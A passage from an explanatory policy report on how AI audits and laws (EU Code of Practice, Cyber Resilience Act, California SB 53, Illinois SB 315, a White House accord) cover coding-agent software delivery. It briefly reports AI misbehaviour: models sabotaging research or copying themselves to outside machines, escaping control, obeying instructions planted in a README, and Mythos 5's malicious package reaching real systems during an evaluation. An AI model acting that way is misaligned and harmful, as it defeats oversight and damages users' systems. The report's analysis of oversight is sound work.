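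Cost is unlikely to stop the largest developers from commissioning audits. A $1 million audit would equal 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Keeping auditors independent is harder. In financial auditing, a firm's independence is usually considered at risk if one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. If an AI auditor had six clients that paid equally, each would supply about 17%. The paper calls for urgent research into payment models that don't make auditors depend on the companies they audit.

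It also cites aviation as a warning. The US regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. In an internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

An audit also goes out of date. The paper proposes examining what changes slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring fast-changing systems automatically. A certificate would lapse when the conditions it depended on no longer held. This approach would suit fast-changing build pipelines much better than a system card does.

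### Whether the build pipeline is in scope

None of the paper's risk categories is specifically about software delivery, but an auditor could examine it under information security. One passage describes the risk of attackers tampering with "training and deployment artifacts", and AAL-2 auditors would review release checklists.

Whether an auditor would examine the release process depends on the audit's level. An AAL-1 auditor with a few weeks to test one system would be unlikely to open a workflow file. An AAL-2 auditor might open one if the sample included the release process, and could have noticed that Anthropic, as VentureBeat reported, did not require anyone to review a finished Claude Code package. An AAL-3 audit covers every company activity unless someone excludes it, but unknown problems in open-source code would still leave some uncertainty.

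The paper also covers only companies that develop frontier models, so an auditor of Meta, for example, would have no right to inspect LiteLLM's build environment. The release procedures in the paper's examples concern the decision to deploy a model, and a developer could follow them perfectly and still release the wrong file.

### Risks that begin before release

Many safety tests take place shortly before a model's release. METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that this is too late for some of the most serious risks, because a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys, by contrast, because they mainly endanger the people who use them.

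METR gives three reasons: someone could steal the weights, employees could secretly misuse the model, and the model could pursue unintended goals, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside machines. Theft is the hardest of these to undo. A company can stop using a model internally or withdraw it from customers, but the weights are worth stealing whether or not anyone uses them.

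METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use and to forecast their next models' abilities. It also asks for stronger security, monitoring of internal use, more openness and better protection for whistleblowers. It still considers tests before release necessary because they can prevent harm by outside users.

A test just before release misses more if the developer has already put the model to use. Developers now use new models heavily in their own research before releasing them, and system cards have begun to cover this. If a model instead sat unused on a secure server, the test would miss little apart from the risk of theft. Evaluations also carry risk before release. Mythos 5's malicious package reached 15 real systems during an evaluation, with no customer involved.

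US policy still treats release as the main checkpoint. A June 2026 executive order asks companies to submit models for voluntary government review 30 days before release, The Next Web reported. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. A company could already have used a model internally for months before either period began. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Fortune (2026), called the decision to keep the rules for these reviews secret "baffling".

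METR's argument for earlier testing only partly applies to software delivery. A compromised package on an engineer's machine could help a thief reach the model's weights before release, so build security belongs among the early precautions. But the agent that customers install keeps changing after release, sometimes every day, and earlier tests would not check those updates.

### Europe's two rulebooks

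The European Union regulates AI models and software products under separate laws. The AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models. They can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones.

The chapter contains ten commitments. A developer that signs it has to write a safety framework, identify and analyse risks, decide whether those risks are acceptable, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and report serious incidents. The Code partly meets METR's objection because it calls for lighter evaluations at set points during development as well as a full assessment before release.

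These requirements focus on the model, although developers must also consider the tools it can use and how they manage risk inside the company. The security commitment concerns unauthorised access to a model, its unauthorised release and its theft, so it clearly covers a stolen copy of the weights. It applies much less clearly to a tampered coding agent that calls the untouched model from a customer's laptop, and none of the ten commitments is about building or distributing such a program.

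Brundage and colleagues find that the Code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers social harms. It covers more than the American state laws they compared it with. But the Code can fully cover information security as they define it and still leave out the client, because their category centres on theft, privacy and sabotage of the AI itself.

The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, starts from the product. It applies to hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network, which would ordinarily include a commercial coding agent. Its main requirements come close to a list of what system cards omit:

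- The manufacturer must not release a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities.
- It must take due care when it uses other people's components, including open-source ones.
- It must keep a machine-readable software bill of materials that covers at least the direct dependencies.
- It must test the product's security regularly and distribute updates securely.

Most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The Act's introductory text gives the example of a severe incident in which an attacker gets malicious code into the channel that delivers a manufacturer's security updates.

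LiteLLM was compromised for the second time on 21 October, about six weeks after that duty began. If LiteLLM counts as a manufacturer that supplies the EU market commercially, it would have had a day to warn the authorities. Even under the new rules, the flaw in how Codex handled branch names would have required a report only if someone had used it in an attack.

One limitation of the Act is that manufacturers can assess their own compliance for most products, without an outside body. Authorities can check afterwards and order a recall, but self-assessment also went wrong at Boeing.

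### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models and places the heaviest duties on those that earn more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from their internal use of models. They must also report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

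SB 53's definitions keep its scope narrow. A catastrophic risk is one in which a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The cybersecurity practices that a company's framework must describe are those that protect unreleased model weights from theft or alteration. Critical safety incidents cover harm from stolen weights, a catastrophe or a model that escapes control. The worm that reached OpenAI's employees took credentials from repositories that held signing certificates, but nothing OpenAI reported about this serious breach would make it a critical safety incident under the law.

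Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, resembles the California law and a similar one in New York but adds an auditor. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and uses the same $500 million threshold for its strictest duties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the subjects a developer's framework must address: assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the internal use of models.

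Developers will also have to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). This partly meets what METR wanted, because it gives a government some view of models that the public can't use. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a developer will also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

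From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will check whether the developer complies with the part of the law on frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026) and will make recommendations. The developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years.

What the auditor examines will therefore depend heavily on what the developer writes. Suppose one company promises in its framework to protect its weights, and another also promises that two people will inspect every published package. An auditor could find the second company in breach for missing one inspection, and pass the first even though it inspects none. Software delivery isn't on LegiScan's list, but it could come under cybersecurity, which is a required subject.

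Brundage and colleagues pointed out before Illinois acted that most AI rules require a company to have a safety policy but contain few standards for what the policy must achieve. They propose letting auditors judge a company against good industry practice as well as its own promises. For software delivery, much of that practice is already written down in documents such as SLSA and NIST's secure development framework.

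Only the attorney general will be able to enforce the Illinois law. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, points out that private citizens cannot sue under it. A customer harmed by a tampered agent would have to sue under a different law.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon both host other developers' models, and Microsoft owns GitHub, which runs npm.

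The single-page accord describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outsider assesses the same controls, and a committee of the board receives the results. The controls in the first layer cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the accord's text.

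That wording is about attacks by a model, and none of the layers covers attacks on the software that delivers one. An earlier sentence, which asks companies to ensure that "their technology behaves as intended", could be read broadly to cover them, since a coding agent that steals passwords after a bad update is not behaving as intended. But the outside auditor assesses the controls the company has set up, so if a company has no controls on its packages, the auditor would have nothing to assess.

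Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing method. The companies have agreed to meet and develop standards, which could cover software delivery, but nobody can enforce the accord if they don't. The omission matters somewhat because the accord's text allows that the steps might one day become law, and a law copied from these four layers would also leave out software delivery.

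### What applies in December 2026

The table sets these texts side by side.

| Text | Object | Main duty | Status in December 2026 | Software delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Model, with some company processes | Assess risks, secure the model and report to the AI Office | Voluntary; the AI Act duties behind it are in force | No commitment devoted to it |
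| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Product | Secure the product, its components and its updates | Incident reporting in force; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Covered |
| California SB 53 | Company, for its frontier models | Publish a framework and report on models and incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 | Not named; cybersecurity duty concerns unreleased weights |
| Illinois SB 315 | Company, for its frontier models | Follow a framework and undergo a yearly independent audit | Not yet in force; audits from 1 January 2028 | Possible under cybersecurity |
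| White House accord | Company, for its frontier models | Set up internal controls, outside assessment and board oversight | Signed but unenforceable | Not named |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law's disclosure statements and whistleblower protections start on 1 January 2027, a year before its framework and audit duties.

In December 2026, a company that sells a coding agent in both Europe and California must therefore assess and report on its most capable models, follow its published framework, and report serious incidents. Of these duties, only the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting requirement clearly covers the delivery of the agent, and it applies after something has gone wrong. None of the five texts yet requires the company to have an outsider inspect how it builds and publishes the agent.

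In 2024, Chinese officials published for comment a draft national security standard for generative AI services that covered both model behaviour and software security. It dealt mostly with training data and the content of answers, but it also told providers to audit their development frameworks and code regularly, with particular attention to flaws in open-source frameworks. That code is mainly what a provider uses to build its model, so the requirement is closer to protecting the build environment than to checking an agent on a customer's machine.

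### One agent under two kinds of law

There are good reasons to keep AI law and product-security law separate. The same division of labour suits both testers and regulators, and product-security authorities already handle vulnerabilities in many kinds of software.

Product law also applies to companies that AI law does not cover. A small firm could build a popular coding agent on another company's model without training anything itself. The firm would be far below the thresholds in California and Illinois, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models would normally fall on the model's developer. The Cyber Resilience Act would still apply to the program the firm sells.

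Some risks depend on both the model and the client software. Suppose a developer reports that its model is acceptably safe as a coding agent, partly because the client asks for approval before deleting files. A later update removes the approval step to save users time. The update has a valid signature, a complete bill of materials and no known vulnerabilities, and the model's weights are unchanged. A security assessor could pass the client and an AI regulator could pass the model, each correctly by their own standards, even though the product had lost a protection that the developer's report relied on.

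A new model can also make an unchanged client more dangerous, for example if it is more likely to follow instructions planted in a README.

The Cyber Resilience Act may allow some joint assessment of a model and the software around it. The Act counts remote processing as part of a product if the manufacturer designed the processing, or had it designed, and the product can't perform one of its functions without it. A coding agent can do very little without its hosted model, so an agent and a model from the same company could plausibly count as one product. An authority might then treat a tendency to obey planted instructions as a security weakness in that product. The argument is weaker when the model comes from another supplier. No authority has had to decide the question yet, because the Act's main duties have not started.

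The laws could be better connected without being merged. Brundage and colleagues accept that a company may hire separate specialists for conventional security, but insist that the lead AI auditor should see their findings and look for gaps between their work and the AI audit. Regulators could similarly ask that the model report list the client version its conclusions depend on, and that the client's security file list the models the assessor tested it with. If the client or a model changed, it would then be clear which document needed another look.

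Companies will have a chance to try this because the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties begin three weeks before the first audit duties in Illinois. A large developer that sells a coding agent in both the EU and Illinois will be preparing its product file and its company audit at the same time.
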